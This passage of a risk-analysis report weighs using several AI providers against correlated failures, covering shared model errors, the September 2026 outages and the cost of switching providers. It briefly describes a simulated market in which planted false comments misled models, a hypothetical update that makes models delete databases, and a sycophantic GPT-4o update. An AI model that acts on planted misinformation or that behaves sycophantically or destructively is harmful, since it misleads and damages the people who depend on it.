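Splitting work equally among several providers does not reduce the expected loss. Suppose each provider pushes two faulty updates a year, and each update would cost a retailer $100,000 if it sent all its customer complaints to that provider. With one provider, the retailer has two losses of $100,000 a year. With four, it has eight losses of $25,000, which also total $200,000. Smaller, more frequent losses are better for a business that could survive losing $25,000 at once but not $100,000, or for a hospital that can manage with a quarter of its systems unreliable but not all of them.

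Splitting work among several providers can make things worse if one provider's mistake is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each provider has a 5 percent chance per year of pushing an update that makes its model delete any database it can reach. A company that gives agents from one provider access to its database has a 5 percent chance of losing it that year. If the company gives access to agents from four providers, and their faults are independent, the chance rises to about 19 percent.

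Correlation matters even more to a customer who keeps a spare provider. If each provider has a serious fault on 5 percent of days and the faults are independent, the spare will be faulty on 5 percent of the days when the main provider is. If the faults have a correlation of 0.3, the spare will be faulty on about a third of those days.

The 0.3 figure is only an assumption. The faulty changes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI explained in 2025 and 2026 had separate causes within each company, such as a new reward signal or a bad server setting. This suggests that faulty updates at different companies have a low correlation, though there have been too few incidents to establish this.

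### Errors that models share without any update

Research on how similarly models behave might seem to suggest a much higher correlation. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios differed in the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and analysts' views. The researchers ran each scenario five times on each model and averaged that model's trades.

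Models will sometimes agree because they are right, since any sensible trader buys when the price is well below the true value. To remove this kind of agreement, the researchers fitted a line predicting each model's trades from the gap between price and true value, then subtracted the predictions from the actual trades. They measured how closely the remaining differences moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

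The more capable the two models were on average, the more their leftover behaviour matched. This held whether capability was measured by a test of knowledge and reasoning (p < 0.001) or by a ranking based on people's preferences (p = 0.001). Sharing a provider made no significant difference (p = 0.28 and 0.39). The researchers calculate that even an unlimited number of such models would leave a variance of 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model. That implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models, so using four would leave about 61 percent of a single model's variance.

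The finding about capability is stronger than the one about providers. The paper lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so any seven of them would give only three pairs from the same provider, and the study could easily have missed a real effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent and the p-values probably overstate the evidence. Ross and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability rises. But Kim and colleagues, who compared more than 350 models, found that they agreed on about 60 percent of wrong answers and pointed to shared architectures as a cause.

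Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main source of correlated failures. This may be true of the errors they measured, but no model in their experiment received an update. They measured persistent tendencies, which models have perhaps because companies train them on similar data with similar aims. A faulty update is usually one company's mistake on one day, so one provider's model can fail while other providers' models with many of the same tendencies keep working.

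Suppose the retailer's program gets 2 percent of complaints wrong with any of four models, and half of these are complaints that fool every model, such as those with a convincing forged photograph of a broken kettle. A faulty update then makes one model wrong on another 1 percent of complaints. If that model handles every complaint, the error rate rises from 2 to 3 percent. If complaints are split evenly among four models from different providers, the overall rate rises only to 2.25 percent. Using four providers therefore prevents three-quarters of the extra errors from that update, but it doesn't prevent errors on complaints that fool every model.

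A shared source of bad information can do far more harm than shared habits. Ross and colleagues also simulated a market in which a language model traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. At full participation, when every agent read eight comments per round claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high, prices ended up five to seven times as far from the true value as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, while all the models tested did so every time when the comments were neutral. The false claims misled models from both Anthropic and Google, so splitting the trades between those companies would probably have helped little.

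Agents can also go wrong together by copying one another. Nagaraj and Lee consider agents that share no model but copy other agents' behaviour, and do so more closely when conditions are bad. In their example, the average loss in the worst 5 percent of periods is 0.292, compared with 0.173 overall, even though each agent's own luck is independent. They assume that copying increases under stress and suggest experiments to test this. The assumption is plausible for trading agents that watch the same market, but there is no reason for the retailer's refund program to copy another shop's.

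All the evidence from Ross and colleagues comes from simulated markets, and none of the models they list is among the strongest of late 2026. If the pattern continues, today's models may behave more alike than those did. That would make a second provider less useful for checking difficult decisions, but a bad update at one company would be no more likely to happen at another.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

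Providers can also fail together for reasons unrelated to their models. On the morning of 3 September 2026, American time, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems. Walker (2026) reported in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common but that all three going down at once is unusual.

Anthropic began investigating errors at 13:26 UTC and said the impact had ended by 16:16, according to status notices reproduced in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists seven affected models, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, so switching from one Claude model to another would have been little use to many customers. Anthropic later blamed an infrastructure issue, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026).

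At OpenAI, a routing error kept some people out of ChatGPT and Codex from about 14:43 to 15:17 UTC. The trouble seems to have lasted longer, because Xinhua mentions another period of errors, and Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) shows an incident from 14:58 to 16:55. After service recovered, OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their mobile devices again.

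Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. It apologised to its "compute partners" (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). These are presumably other companies that run their software on SpaceXAI's computers.

Cornelißen points out that anyone using a coding agent that morning had no obvious alternative, because the three most likely choices were all having problems. The retailer's program, which normally called Claude, might still have been able to switch to an OpenAI model, because the accounts of OpenAI's problems concern ChatGPT and Codex and do not mention the API.

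Xinhua reported that no public information confirmed a common cause. The more often each service has problems, the less surprising a coincidence would be. If each of the three had an outage on one day in twenty, independently of the others, all three would have one on the same day about once in 22 years. If each had one on one day in five, this would happen about three times a year, though the outages would not always overlap. The companies gave different explanations, but an infrastructure issue at one and an outage at another's computing centre could still be connected.

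An earlier outage had a clearer cause outside the AI company. OpenAI (2026) traced nearly seven hours of disruption on 23 July to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure supplier, which interrupted traffic to and from one region. Service had begun to recover when the supplier's automatic protection against traffic floods, a common form of attack, disrupted it again. A customer with two AI providers could lose both this way if the providers relied on the same supplier in the same region, and the customer might not know that they did.

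None of the companies blamed a faulty model for these outages. The outages are evidence that crash failures at different providers can coincide, but they provide little evidence about whether behavioural failures do.

### What it takes to switch

Even if the second provider is working normally, it may be a poor substitute. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, notes that language models are sensitive to small changes in prompt wording. A developer who has spent months adjusting the prompt and the surrounding software to one model may find that another responds quite differently.

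Suppose the retailer's main model gets 2 percent of complaints wrong, while the spare, using a prompt written for the main model, gets 6 percent wrong. A faulty update raises the main model's error rate to 3 percent. Switching to the spare would double the mistakes, from 300 a day to 600. The spare might still be worth using during an outage, because complaints would otherwise have to wait.

A spare model with its own carefully tested prompt might get 2.5 percent wrong, and switching to it would then prevent 50 mistakes a day. But the retailer would have to maintain two prompts and two sets of tests, and repeat the work whenever either provider retired a model. Little evidence seems to have been published on how much this costs. The insurers claim that most developers keep a second provider ready, but the claim is less reassuring because they don't say how many have tested the spare on their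 real work.

Switching to a backup provider may also work for one customer but fail when many switch at once, because the extra traffic could overload that provider. *OpenAI ChatGPT Down?*, in International Business Times, reported that people moved to Claude, Gemini and Copilot during one ChatGPT outage. If a provider with 40 percent of all traffic failed, and its customers moved in equal numbers to two others with 30 percent each, both would have to handle two-thirds more traffic than usual. One provider's failure would then make the others more likely to fail. No evidence shows that this caused the September outages, and OpenAI blamed a routing error.

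#### Whether anything would trigger the switch

The outages of 3 September would have triggered an automatic switch because requests failed. The faulty changes of 2025 and 2026 probably would not have, so a customer with a working backup would have kept using the sycophantic GPT-4o or the misrouted Claude until someone noticed the problem and decided to switch.

Splitting the work among providers needs no trigger, but it can make a fault harder to find. The retailer's staff check 100 decisions a day and need 38 days to detect a rise in the error rate from 2 to 3 percent. With four providers, only 25 of those decisions come from the affected model, so detection takes 152 days. That model also makes 25 extra mistakes a day instead of 100, so the retailer has made 3,800 extra mistakes either way by the time it detects the fault. It can also expect four times as many faults with four providers.

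Splitting the work among four providers helps more if the provider finds the fault before the retailer does. If the provider fixed the model after 30 days, the retailer would have made 750 extra mistakes, compared with 3,000 if it had used only that provider. Splitting the work therefore helps most with faults that providers or other customers will catch, and least with faults that only the retailer could recognise, such as a model misapplying the retailer's refund policy.

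A second model may be more useful for comparison than as a spare. Suppose the retailer sends every complaint to two models. Each gets 2 percent wrong, and half of each model's errors are on complaints the other also gets wrong. The models then disagree about 2 percent of complaints. If an update makes one of them wrong on another 1 percent, the disagreement rises to 3 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 3,800 complaints, which is less than half a day's worth at 10,000 a day. Staff would have had to check as many by hand, but a computer can count disagreements without knowing which answer is right.

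The retailer would have to pay for two models to do the work of one, and staff would still have to read some of the complaints on which the models disagree to find out which model had got worse. There would be about 300 of these a day, so reading 100 would probably be enough. But comparing the models would not catch complaints that fool both, including those with the forged photographs.
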